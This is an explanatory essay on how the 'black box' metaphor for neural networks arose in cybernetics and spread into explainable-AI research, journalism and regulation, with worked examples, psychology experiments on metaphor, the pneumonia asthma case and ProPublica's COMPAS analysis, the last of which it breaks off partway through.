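# How the black box metaphor shaped AI research and regulation

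## What calling a neural network a black box means

In engineering, a black box is a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs. The phrase dates from the 1940s and spread through cybernetics, the post-war study of control and feedback in machines and living things. It is now a common description of neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most of what is called artificial intelligence (AI). A research field called explainable AI aims to make the outputs of these systems understandable to their users, and legislators have written transparency and explanation requirements into privacy law and the European Union's AI Act.

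Critics complain that the phrase "black box" has hidden how much researchers have learned about the insides of networks, and that it has led people to treat an explanation as a guarantee of safety. Both complaints assume that the metaphor changed what people did, but it may only have named a difficulty that already existed. Understanding that difficulty helps in judging which is true.

### A network small enough to read

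A neural network is a long calculation. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or codes that stand for words. The program multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple function. It repeats this layer after layer until it produces the final numbers. Programmers choose the layout, but training sets the weights. Training starts with random values and, over many examples, adjusts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the errors.

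Here is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. The function ReLU ("rectified linear unit") leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and it is easy to explain why. The value h1 counts the inputs that are 1, and h2 is 0 unless both are 1. The output is h1, minus 2 when both inputs are 1.

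Now suppose that someone can submit inputs and read the output but cannot see the formulas. After four queries, this person has the whole right-hand column of the table and may think the matter is settled. But a different network, ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), gives the same four answers by measuring the gap between the two inputs. The networks differ on inputs that nobody tried, such as ½ and ½, where the network in the table gives 1 and the other gives 0. Looking inside is useful in practice because anyone who can read the formulas can predict this without running a test.

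A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, does similar arithmetic with billions of weights. Anyone who has the model's file can print any weight and record every intermediate number for any input. But for most of the network, nobody has a description like "h1 counts the inputs that are on". Mechanistic interpretability research tries to supply such descriptions by working out, from a network's weights and internal activity, the steps by which it computes.

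A chatbot is a black box in the engineer's sense to a customer who types questions into a website, but not to its developer. The developer can see every number in the network but finds the numbers hard to make sense of.

### Secrecy, missing skill and complexity

Everyday usage does not separate these situations, and it adds others. *Looking inside the black box* (2025), a linguistic analysis of 288 articles from the German-language press of 2020 to 2022, sorts uses of the phrase into four categories. It can be a technical term, as for the flight recorder, which investigators open to learn what happened. It can also mean something that people do not understand, something that somebody conceals on purpose, or something concealed with malicious intent. One newspaper used it in this last sense for a country whose rulers had cut off the internet for six days. Journalists also applied the phrase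 to puberty, train delays and the amount of food a household throws away. A reader who sees it in an article about AI may therefore take it as a remark about mathematics or as an accusation.

A system is opaque to a person who does not understand it. *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three sources of this opacity: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and complexity at the scale on which machine learning operates.

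A bank's credit scoring can be opaque to an applicant for three reasons. The bank may score applicants with a ten-row table of points and keep the table secret. The remedy is to disclose it to the applicant or, if the bank has a fair reason to guard the table, to an auditor. In the second case, the bank has published its scoring program, but the applicant cannot read code. Teaching, a plain-language account, or someone who can read the program on the applicant's behalf would help. In the third case, the bank uses a large neural network, and its own engineers cannot say what the weights do. Burrell traced this kind of opacity to a mismatch between calculation in very many dimensions and the way people reason. Neither disclosure nor a programming course removes it. The bank could switch to a simpler model, wait for research that makes networks readable, or decide not to use such a model for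 loans.

A remedy for one kind of opacity may not fix another. If the bank publishes the weights of its large network, the applicant gets a file of several billion numbers. Replacing the network with a ten-row table doesn't help the applicant either if the bank keeps the table secret. Many commercial systems are opaque in all three ways, which is one reason that using a single phrase for all three is both convenient and risky.

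Transparency and explanation mean different things in this debate. Transparency is making information about a system, or about the organisation behind it, available to others. An explanation is a statement, addressed to a particular person, of why a system gave a particular output, such as "we refused the loan because you have missed two payments since March". Either can exist without the other. A developer can publish a model's weights without explaining any of its outputs, and a lender can give a reason for refusing a loan while revealing little else about its secret model. The stated reason may also be wrong. A post-hoc explanation is produced after the fact by a separate method that leaves the model unchanged, so somebody still has to check that the stated reason matches what the model computed.

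A model is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. A short scoring table and the two-input network above are interpretable, but an ordinary large network is not.

Permission to access a model is separate from understanding it. Black-box access lets someone only query the model, while white-box access lets them inspect its weights and internal activity. An engineer with white-box access may still understand very little of what is there, and an outsider can learn a good deal from queries alone. For example, an outsider can find out whether the bank's model refuses women more often than men with the same finances by submitting matched applications and counting the refusals.

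### How an image might steer a decision

In The Hedgehog Review, the artist and researcher Kevin Hamilton noted that the idea of "opening the black box" kept recurring in calls to action on algorithms. Hamilton asked how the image might be shaping people's approach to these systems before they considered the social and political side.

Calling a neural network a black box may lead people to think that the remedy is to open it, and that the contents will then make sense. This is true of a secret scoring table, but not of a large network, which contains billions of unlabelled weights. People focused on opening the box may also overlook useful measures that don't require anyone to see inside the model. For example, a regulator can require a bank to test its model's decisions against what borrowers later did, to correct bad records, or to have a member of staff reconsider a refusal. It can also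 make the bank pay for wrongful refusals.

That is a psychological claim, and it might be false. People may say "black box" the way they say "deadline", without picturing anything.

### Experiments on metaphor and policy

Psychologists have tested whether a metaphor can move people towards a policy, most famously with crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) began by asking 28 people what a city should do about a literal virus or wild beast. Those who imagined a virus all wanted to find its source and prevent its spread, while those who imagined a beast all wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it.

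In one experiment, 485 students read a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and the other half read that it was a "virus infecting" the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then proposed remedies in their own words. In the beast group, 74% proposed enforcement (more police, more prisons, harsher penalties), compared with 56% in the virus group. Most students said the statistics had influenced them, and only 15 mentioned the metaphor.

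In an online version with 253 people, the two reports differed by a single word, and the gap was about as large, at 71% against 54%. When people instead supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor, the two groups answered almost identically (64% and 65%). When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of the beast group wanted to look further into the police or the prisons, against 22% of the virus group, but this difference disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that readers fit later facts into a picture they already hold. If so, the phrase "black box" could have a similar effect, because many people meet it before they know anything else about neural networks.

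Three years later, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers challenged the finding in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They objected that the original design had no neutral version of the report and no measure of what people thought beforehand, and that the text contained other metaphors ("defense systems have weakened") that could have caused the effect. Their experiments followed up *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), a second set of crime experiments by the original pair, in which people chose from a list of measures. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers added "crime is a problem" as a control and left the supporting metaphors out of half of their texts. Participants ranked five measures and scored one point for each enforcement measure in their top two, so scores ran from 0 to 2.

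Four experiments found no effect of describing crime as a beast or a virus. The first had 253 participants in the Netherlands, and the other three had 259, 252 and 1,026 in the United States. In the two experiments that measured opinion beforehand, reading about crime made people more favourable to enforcement whatever the wording. The average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among the Dutch and from 0.75 to 1.15 among the Americans. The researchers made the last experiment much larger because they calculated that the first three had little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect. The average scores in the last experiment were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the plain "problem".

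Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that one item on the list had changed its meaning. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated neighbourhood watch programmes at 59 in 2011 but at 37 in 2014. They pooled part of the data from Steen's largest experiment with a new sample of their own, counted neighbourhood watch as reform, and looked only at each person's first choice. They found that 34.0% of beast readers and 29.6% of virus readers chose enforcement. Under the old coding, virus readers in the same pooled data were more likely to choose enforcement. The reclassification is probably reasonable, since it rests on a new survey, but an effect whose direction depends on how one answer is classified is not robust.

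In their cleaner test, they dropped the disputed item and asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and school reform. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. There is also some outside support. FORRT's *Metaphors We Think With*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Christmann and Göhring's (2016) German-language replication of the 2011 study as successful.

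A metaphor probably can shift answers of this kind by roughly five to eight percentage points, well below the 18 in the original experiment. In the 2015 choice between patrols and schools, being a Democrat or a Republican made a difference of 22 points, nearly three times the effect of the metaphor, whereas the claim in 2011 was that a metaphor could make more difference than party.

None of these experiments concerned AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports one that did. American participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of the packets described the systems in human terms, and half avoided doing so. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, the value of safety testing,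 and AI's overall effect on society. Across the 815 people in the final sample, the human-like wording made little or no difference to the answers. A separate group's views did change after they read articles that warned of catastrophe, so the questions could detect a change.

This is good evidence against a strong immediate effect of wording on the general public, but weaker evidence about the black box metaphor. In one pair of passages, both versions included the claim that nobody fully understands large language models. One then referred to how the models "think", and the other to "the mechanisms behind them". Because both groups read the claim of opacity, the study did not measure its effect. Hou and colleagues also leave open that repeated exposure over a long time could matter, and researchers and legislative drafters who have worked with a phrase for years have had that exposure. But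 they also know far more about the technology than a survey participant does, which ought to make them harder to sway.

### From survey answers to law

The evidence that metaphors affect policy itself consists of cases. *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, describes five points at which a metaphor can affect what happens to a technology: which inventions attract engineers and money, which academic fields study the effects, which problems reach the regulatory agenda, which policy tools look natural, and how legislators and courts fit the technology into existing law. Maas lists 55 analogies for AI, from "brain" and "alien" to "the new electricity". The review also cites the crime experiment and notes that even among people who had read about a virus, most still chose enforcement.

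Some of the cases are more persuasive than others. For over a decade the US military framed the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space, and Maas links this to the military's growing role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. But an organisation that already wanted that role would have had good reason to favour the word, so the policy may have produced the metaphor. The courtroom examples show more clearly how a metaphor can affect the law. Judges in common-law countries decide cases partly by analogy, and when they accept one, they apply an existing rule to the new case. Artists suing the makers of image generators have called these models sophisticated "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their training pictures. Some on the other side compare the models to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting.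 The makers would have copying to answer for if a court accepted the first comparison, but possibly none if it accepted the second.

"Black box" has its own entry in the LawAI list. According to Maas, the term draws policymakers' attention to opacity, the limits of explanation, the risk of losing human control and understanding, and a lack of accountability. It may also draw attention away from the human decisions and value judgments behind a system, and make the technology look monolithic, incomprehensible and unalterable. The impression that it is unalterable is the most serious of these in practice, because a bank can retrain its network, or replace it with a table, without first understanding what the old weights did.

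Maas does not think that a metaphor can be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, and suggests asking of each one what it leaves out and what follows from the omission. That is sensible advice for somebody choosing words today. To find out whether a metaphor had an influence in the past takes a different sort of evidence, since nearly everyone who writes about opaque software uses the phrase, including people whom it never influenced. Three tests help to tell the cases apart:

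- The phrase appears in the documents that founded the programme or law: the call for proposals, the preamble, the drafters' own reasons. If it turns up only in later commentary, a claim of influence is hard to sustain. If it is there from the start, that shows only that the founders had the image to hand.
- The remedy follows from the image more than from the problem. If a bank refuses people because its records are wrong, a duty to correct the records follows from the problem. A duty to reveal the workings of the model follows from the picture of a closed box.
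- People neglected a workable alternative. It has to have been workable at the time, which in practice means that somebody was already proposing it, or using it elsewhere. Where no such alternative existed, those in charge took the only course open to them, and they would have taken it under any other name.

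## 1940 to 2001: from sealed equipment to neural networks

Engineers used the idea of a black box before they had the term. In 1937 Feldtkeller, a German telecommunications engineer, described a "closed box with four terminals" whose contents were not known in detail. Two terminals were for the incoming signal and two for the outgoing one. The box could stretch from a broadcasting aerial to a distant receiver, so it did not have to be an object. Thomas Fischer and Andrei Cretu, who tell this history in Gómez-Venegas's collection *Frictions* (2023), think the term probably came from this German-language work on circuits that engineers could not reach or identify.

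Others trace the term to wartime radar. In 1940 the physicist Edward Bowen carried a cavity magnetron, a device that generates microwaves for radar, from Britain to the United States in a sealed black case. The historian Philipp von Hilgers treats this as the original black box. Geitz, Vater and Zimmer-Merkle (2020), in *Black Boxes*, summarise that account but find another more plausible, in which Harold S. Black developed a feedback amplifier at Bell Laboratories in 1934 and the device became known as "Black's box". The historian Peter Galison points to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose radar laboratory kept amplifiers and filters in black-speckled cases. Brittain (1985), in *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age*, calls the British mission's container a "black box", but the phrase was common by 1985, so this is poor evidence of what anyone called it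 in 1940.

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch later recalled a meeting at Princeton in January 1945 about two imaginary boxes captured from the Germans. The first had exploded when somebody opened it, so the participants had good reason to leave the second closed, and nobody objected to its being closed. They had to work out what it did, and how, from its labelled inputs and outputs. They probably did not use the words "black box".

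### Ashby's method

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby turned the puzzle into a general method. In January 1951 he hosted a small meeting at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, where Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, talked about the "problem of the black box". Ashby devoted a chapter of his 1956 cybernetics textbook to the problem. In one of his examples, a secret, sealed bomb-sight had gone wrong, and someone had to decide without opening it whether it was worth repairing. In another, a child learned to work a door handle without seeing the latch.

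The experimenter first decides which inputs and outputs to count, then varies the inputs and keeps a timed record of everything that happens. If nothing is known about the box, choosing the next input by throwing dice is as defensible as any other plan. The experimenter then checks whether the same combination of input and output always leads to the same next output. If it does, the whole record can be reduced to a table that lists each combination and the output that follows it.

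In Ashby's worked example the box has two input settings, α and β, and can show four outputs: f, g, h and j. The record covers 17 moments. Three times the box showed h with the input at α, and each time it showed j next. The other combinations were just as regular, which gives this table:

| Output now | Next output, input at α | Next output, input at β |
|---|---|---|
| f | f | h |
| g | j | never tried |
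| h | j | h |
| j | f | f |

The experimenter can now predict the box, with one exception. The state g appeared only once, at the start, and no entry in the table leads back to it, so nobody can fill the gap. Ashby's more dramatic example of this problem was a new type of enemy mine that explodes during the investigation.

When the same combination leads to different results, the experimenter has left out a variable, as when a chemist gets erratic results until he accounts for traces of chloride. The experimenter can add variables until the behaviour becomes regular, or settle for predicting averages.

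Ashby held that, once the inputs and outputs are chosen, everything anyone can learn about a box comes from rearranging the record of its behaviour. That record does not determine the wiring, because indefinitely many different circuits produce the same behaviour. For example, the two small networks in the previous section agreed on all four queries. Ashby accepted this limit because he thought people deal all day with systems whose insides they cannot fully inspect. The philosopher Hanson treated the black box as a stage in the growth of a scientific theory. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) describes his sequence, in which a theory starts as a black box, becomes a grey box with some visible structure, and finally becomes a glass box.

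### What testing can settle

Suppose a black box has n on-off switches and one lamp, and the lamp depends only on the current switch settings. There are 2^n possible settings, and all of them must be tested to determine how the box behaves. The lamp can be on or off for each setting, so there are 2^(2^n) possible boxes. Three switches give 8 settings and 256 possible boxes, and five give 32 settings and 4,294,967,296 possible boxes.

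For a box with n yes/no inputs, each new test halves the number of candidates, so 2^n tests, one for each setting, leave exactly one. With five inputs, 32 tests are enough to identify the box's behaviour from 4.3 billion possibilities, though not its wiring. This method is impractical for large inputs. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 yes/no inputs and about 10^236 settings, too many for anyone to test.

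Memory causes a different problem, because a box that has it can change its behavior after testing stops. If a box with one switch and one lamp has no memory, the lamp can respond to the switch in only four ways, and two tests are enough to identify which. But the box might contain a counter that makes the lamp follow the switch a thousand times and then do the opposite. A tester who stops after a thousand trials will reach the wrong answer, and even a million trials would be too few for a box that counts to a million. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) includes this limit in its definition of a black box as a system about which observers can have no more information than a finite list of observed inputs and outputs.

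Edward Moore's *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) proved the general result that, for any machine with a finite number of internal states and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in some other one. Under some further conditions, a tester who knows in advance how many states the machine has can learn more, but the tester cannot find that number by observing the machine from outside.

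Moore also showed that a test can destroy the information it was meant to collect. Here is a machine with four internal states, two buttons and a lamp:

| State | Lamp | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

The tester knows this whole table and sees that the lamp is off, so the machine is in A, B or C. Pressing button 0 sends both A and C to D, and no later test can reveal which of the two it was. Pressing button 1 instead sends both A and B to C, after which those two cannot be told apart. Whichever button the tester presses first, one distinction is lost. With two identical copies of the machine, the tester could avoid this by pressing a different button on each. Engineers with one captured device cannot do that, but anyone testing a computer program can usually restart it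 from the same state.

Ashby built a machine, the Ashby Box, to let students experience the difficulty. It had two switches and two lamps, and he used it at the University of Illinois in the 1960s. Heinz von Foerster, who ran the laboratory, remembered finding graduate students working on it late at night, sure that they nearly had the answer. They were still there at six in the morning, and Ashby then told them that there were 10^126 possibilities.

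Fischer and Cretu worked backwards from that number. Two switches have four settings and two lamps have four patterns, so there are 4^4, or 256, possible boxes without memory. If a box has 52 internal states, and each state can behave like any of those 256 boxes, there are 256^52, or about 1.7 × 10^125, possibilities. A rotary switch common in old telephone exchanges also has 52 positions. They built a copy on this plan and found it as unpredictable as the original. Whether the original works that way is still a guess, because its last owner let nobody else open it and opened it himself only to oil it.

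### Wiener's white box

Wiener was more interested in building a working copy of a black box than in diagnosing it. In the preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (1948), he described a "white box" alongside the black box. A white box was a device built to a known plan to produce a chosen relation between input and output. It could be made to match a black box by roughly the following procedure.

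The experimenter feeds the same random electrical noise into the black box and into a set of simple circuits whose workings are known. Two of these circuits are chosen so that their outputs, u1 and u2, each have an average square of 1 and their product averages 0. Suppose that the black box, unknown to the experimenter, puts out 3·u1 − 2·u2. Multiplying its output by u1 at every moment and averaging gives 3, and doing the same with u2 gives −2. The experimenter then adds the outputs of the known circuits in those proportions to make a device that does what the black box does. Wiener's own scheme used many more circuits and could also handle boxes whose output was not a simple sum.

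The experimenter knows every part of the copy but has learned nothing certain about the parts of the original. This distinction became relevant again thirty years later, when researchers began to build readable copies of neural networks.

In *Building the Black Box*, Petrick (2020) traces the concept through the cyberneticians' personal writings and publications and finds that it kept changing. It began as an unnamed idea about inputs and outputs, became a way of representing the human brain, and ended with white boxes that might replicate black ones. Wiener called "black box" and "white box" terms "of not very well determined usage". In The Hedgehog Review, Hamilton describes the post-war black box as two metaphors, one for the computer and one for the mind. Both could easily be applied to neural networks, which their inventors modelled loosely on the brain.

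### When success closes the box

In 1987 the French sociologist Bruno Latour gave the phrase a different meaning, applying it to many elements that "are made to act as one". By 1999 he was writing of "blackboxing", in which scientific and technical work is "made invisible by its own success". A lecturer treats an overhead projector as a single thing until it breaks down and a repairer opens it to find many parts, each with its own makers and history. Geitz and colleagues stress that a finished black box in this sense is one whose making people have forgotten.

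Latour's meaning reverses the cybernetic one. Ashby's experimenter studies a box closely because nobody knows how it works, whereas Latour's users ignore a box because it works, even though somebody may understand every part of it. Opening one of Latour's boxes therefore means recovering the decisions, quarrels and interests that went into it, which a wiring diagram does not show.

Langdon Winner, a political theorist, thought this sort of opening missed the point. In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), he argued that the sociologists described in detail how technologies came to be but neglected how they then affected people. They studied the groups that took part in the design, said little about those who had never had a voice, and were reluctant to judge whether a technology was good or bad. Some of this criticism is unfair to a field that was still young, but the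 central objection also holds outside sociology. A complete account of how a bank chose its scoring model, or of how the model calculates, does not settle whether the bank should use it.

### Why neural networks got the name

Programmers complained about software they could not understand long before neural networks were common, as an essay in Eurozine documents. In 1964 the novelist Stanisław Lem predicted machines whose structure nobody would understand and called them black boxes, "a term frequently used by experts". Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher, pointed out in 1967 that when several people write one program, none of them may know the whole of it. Joseph Weizenbaum gave a chapter to "incomprehensible programs" in 1976, and blamed size, time and the departure of the original programmers. In 1987 a journalist at Der Spiegel, talking to Weizenbaum and another computer scientist about ordinary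 code, said that complex programs were often impenetrable even to their programmers, who then fell back on "the 'black box' model".

Expert systems seemed to avoid this problem. They applied rules that their builders had collected from specialists, each in the form "if these things are true, conclude that". MYCIN, an expert system written at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections. A doctor could ask why it had requested a particular test result, or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would print the rules involved. Producing the explanation took little extra work because the program had used the same rules to get its answer.

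Neural networks returned to favour after 1986, when researchers popularised an efficient way of training them. Unlike expert systems, they had no rules to print, and anyone choosing between the two around 1990 could see the difference. By 1997 engineers knew "black box" as a criticism, and the comparison with expert systems made it more damaging. *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black Boxes?*, published that year by Benítez, Castro and Requena, argued that the networks were not, because a common type can be rewritten exactly as a set of fuzzy rules.

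The comparison made expert systems look more transparent than they were. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, showed in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) how much MYCIN's rules left out. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug discolours growing teeth, but the program did not contain that reason, so a doctor who asked for an explanation saw only the rule. This accurately described the calculation but was not enough for a doctor who wanted to know when an exception was safe.

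### Getting rules out of a network

Researchers responded by trying to make networks produce rules as well. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed these attempts in *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks*. They wanted rules partly to give users explanations and partly to let people check a network before trusting it where safety was at stake. They sorted the methods by how much each used the network's internal structure.

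"Decompositional" methods derive rules from a network's weights, one unit at a time. For example, a unit in a bank's network might switch on when 3a + 2b + 2c is greater than 4, where a, b and c are each 1 or 0 and stand for a missed payment, a low income and a new job. A missed payment with either a low income or a new job gives 5, which switches the unit on. A low income with a new job gives only 4, and no single item gives more than 3, so the unit follows the rule "a missed payment, and either a low income or a new job". The method does this for every unit and then chains the rules together from input to output.

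The method requires checking 2^n combinations for a unit with n inputs, so researchers needed shortcuts for units with many inputs. It also assumes that each unit is either on or off, but in practice units usually give graded values, so the rules describe a coarser network than the real one.

"Pedagogical" methods leave the weights alone and treat the network as a teacher to be questioned. The best known is TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). It produces a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. TREPAN works as follows:

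1. Give the trained network the original examples and write down its answers. These replace the true answers, because the aim is to copy the network, mistakes included.
2. Start with a tree that has no questions and gives everyone the same verdict.
3. Find the branch where a new question would do most to bring the tree into line with the network. This favours branches that many cases reach and where tree and network often disagree.
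4. If too few examples reach that branch, invent more. TREPAN makes up plausible cases that fit the branch and asks the network about them.
5. Choose the question that best separates the network's different answers. It may take the form "are at least two of these three things true?", which keeps the tree short.
6. Repeat until the branches are nearly uniform or the tree reaches a size limit.

The fourth step cleverly solves a problem with ordinary tree-building programs, which run short of data as the branches divide. TREPAN can get the network's output for as many new inputs as it needs. It requires only black-box access to the network, and it builds a white box in Wiener's sense. Several methods developed after 2016 use the same idea to explain single predictions.

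It also has the white box's weakness. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle separated a rule set's accuracy (how often it is right) from its fidelity (how often it agrees with the network). At 92% fidelity, the tree disagrees with the network on 8 applicants in 100, and for those applicants it explains a decision the network did not make. Even where the two agree, they may have reached the same verdict in different ways. Adding branches raises the tree's fidelity but makes it harder to read, and a tree with thousands of branches is opaque even if it is faithful.

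The image of a closed box may have encouraged this research, but the remedy took the form of rules because expert systems used rules and customers already expected them.

### The asthma rule

An influential story about opaque models comes from a 1990s pneumonia project. Doctors wanted to predict which patients were likely to die so they could admit those patients to hospital and treat the rest at home. Rich Caruana, who trained neural networks for the project, told the story with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

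On one data set, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted factors, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. But another team had trained a program to learn readable rules from the same kind of records, and one rule it learned was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

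Doctors know that asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the records was real, but it arose because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked. Suppose 10 in 100 pneumonia patients die overall, and those with asthma would die at a rate of 20 in 100 with ordinary care but 5 in 100 with intensive care. If nearly all the patients with asthma get intensive care, their recorded death rate will be about 5 in 100, and asthma will look protective. A hospital that sent these patients home because of the prediction would deny them the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

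The network had learned from similar records, so it had presumably picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem, now that they knew about it, but they worried that the network might contain other errors of this kind that no readable rule had exposed. They judged the network too risky for patients and chose logistic regression.

The pneumonia project may have given up less accuracy for the sake of understanding than the usual account implies. *An Evaluation of Machine-Learning Methods for Predicting Pneumonia Mortality* (Cooper et al., 1997), the project's main comparison, covered eight kinds of model, including a neural network, trained on 9,847 patients and tested on another 4,352. A model's error rate was the share of patients it marked as likely to survive who then died. Over the range that mattered for sending patients home, all the models' error rates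 were within one percentage point of each other.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to the pneumonia data with a model that adds up a separate curve for each factor, plus some terms for pairs of factors. It scored 0.858, slightly better than both logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest (0.846), a method that pools the votes of many decision trees. Oddly, it also learned to treat asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. But a doctor can look at every curve, and so could see those terms and remove or redraw them.

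Both readable models still learned the error, but their readability let someone with medical knowledge notice it. Querying the network would also have revealed the asthma error, by submitting the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the risks. But somebody would have had to think of testing asthma first, whereas a reader can spot suspect rules in a list without knowing in advance what to look for. Because the difficulty was real and a workable alternative was available, the researchers would probably have made the same choice even if nobody had ever used the term "black box".

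### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had worked for years as a consultant, thought his profession had the opposite fault. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), he drew nature as a black box, with measurements x going in and results y coming out. One culture of statisticians fills the box with an assumed mechanism, such as a weighted sum plus random error, and estimates its parameters from the data. The other leaves the inside unknown and looks for any procedure that predicts y from x, judging it by its errors on new cases. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought they had been presenting confident conclusions about their own models as conclusions about nature.

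He also argued that a reader can fully understand a model and still be misled by it. Suppose that a researcher has 30 possible factors and wants the best formula that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five. Many of the resulting formulas will predict almost equally well, but each implies that different factors matter.

Breiman accepted that the most accurate methods were often the hardest to interpret. He gave his own random forests top marks for prediction and a failing grade for interpretability. But he rejected the idea that statisticians had to choose between accuracy and understanding. He thought they wanted reliable information about how inputs and outputs were related, and that they could learn more of this by probing an accurate model from outside to see which factors it relied on than by using a simple model that fitted badly.

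In a reply printed in the journal, Bradley Efron said that at first sight the paper looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He was using the term for the statistician's tool, whereas Breiman had used it for nature. David Cox made the more practical objection that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in which the data were collected, and that a good record on past cases is then not enough without some understanding of the process behind them. This was true of the pneumonia patients with asthma, because their records came from hospitals that had given them intensive care, and the prediction was meant to help decide who could stay at home.

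## 2008 to 2023: how the phrase spread in journalism and social criticism

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could make its film recommendations 10% more accurate. The leading teams combined many models, as Breiman's random forests do, but took the idea much further. In November 2008 the New York Times reported that Chris Volinsky, a statistician on one of these teams, admitted that its program had become "a black box, its internal logic unknowable". The German writer Kathrin Passig repeated the line in a 2012 article and later asked Volinsky on Twitter whether it was accurate. Passig reports in Eurozine that he called it a fair quote, because the final entry combined more than 800 models and nobody could fully comprehend that.

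Pooling predictions helps because models make different mistakes. If a viewer is going to give a film 4 stars, and one model predicts 4.5 and another 3.7, their average of 4.1 is closer than either. IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* explains that the winning entry had so many models partly because rival teams had to merge to stay competitive. The team's members could describe any one of the models, and the rules required the winner to explain publicly how the method worked. "Black box" here referred only to complexity, and the program's errors could do little harm beyond recommending a film someone disliked.

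### A book about secrecy

Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, probably did more than anyone else to bring the phrase into politics, and he applied it mainly to things that companies hide on purpose. *The Black Box Society* (Pasquale, 2015) plays on two meanings of "black box", the flight recorder and the engineer's closed system. Companies record their customers ever more closely, but the customers cannot find out what happens to the records. A bad credit score may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the borrower will never learn exactly how the agency calculated the score.

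Pasquale described three ways of keeping a black box closed. "Real" secrecy relies on a lock or a password. Legal secrecy is a duty of silence, such as the one a bank employee owes to customers. Obfuscation includes answering an investigator's request with 30 million pages. Pasquale called the result opacity, which he defined as "remediable incomprehensibility", a definition that implies the problem can be fixed.

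Alan Greenspan, a former head of the US central bank, did not assume this. He had called modern markets "unredeemably opaque" and held that no regulator could get more than a glimpse of their workings. Pasquale noted that if this were true, leaving the markets alone would seem the only reasonable policy. But banks might be keeping their dealings opaque to avoid regulation, in which case the opacity would be a reason to regulate them. Critics of AI companies later made much the same argument.

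Pasquale thought secrecy mattered more than complexity at technology companies. That was a fair description of ranking formulas that engineers had written by hand, but it was already becoming outdated. In October 2015, Google disclosed that RankBrain, a system that had learned from data, was helping to order its search results.

Pasquale's proposals went beyond opening the black box. He wanted more disclosure, but warned that financiers had responded to earlier disclosure rules with more complicated transactions. Where the added complexity brought no real gain in efficiency, he argued, regulators should limit it. Nicole Dewandre reviewed the book in *The Human Condition and The Black Box Society* while advising the European Commission department that later drafted the AI Act, but her review is weak evidence that the book influenced the law.

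### COMPAS

The program COMPAS fits Pasquale's description closely. American courts and prisons use it to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. An official fills in a 137-item questionnaire from interviews and criminal records, and the program returns scores from 1 to 10. The company that sold it, then called Northpointe, did not publish how the program weighted the answers.

In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica tested the scores without seeing the formula. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and looked up who faced new charges within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

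| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share flagged as risky | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those who did reoffend, share scored as low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
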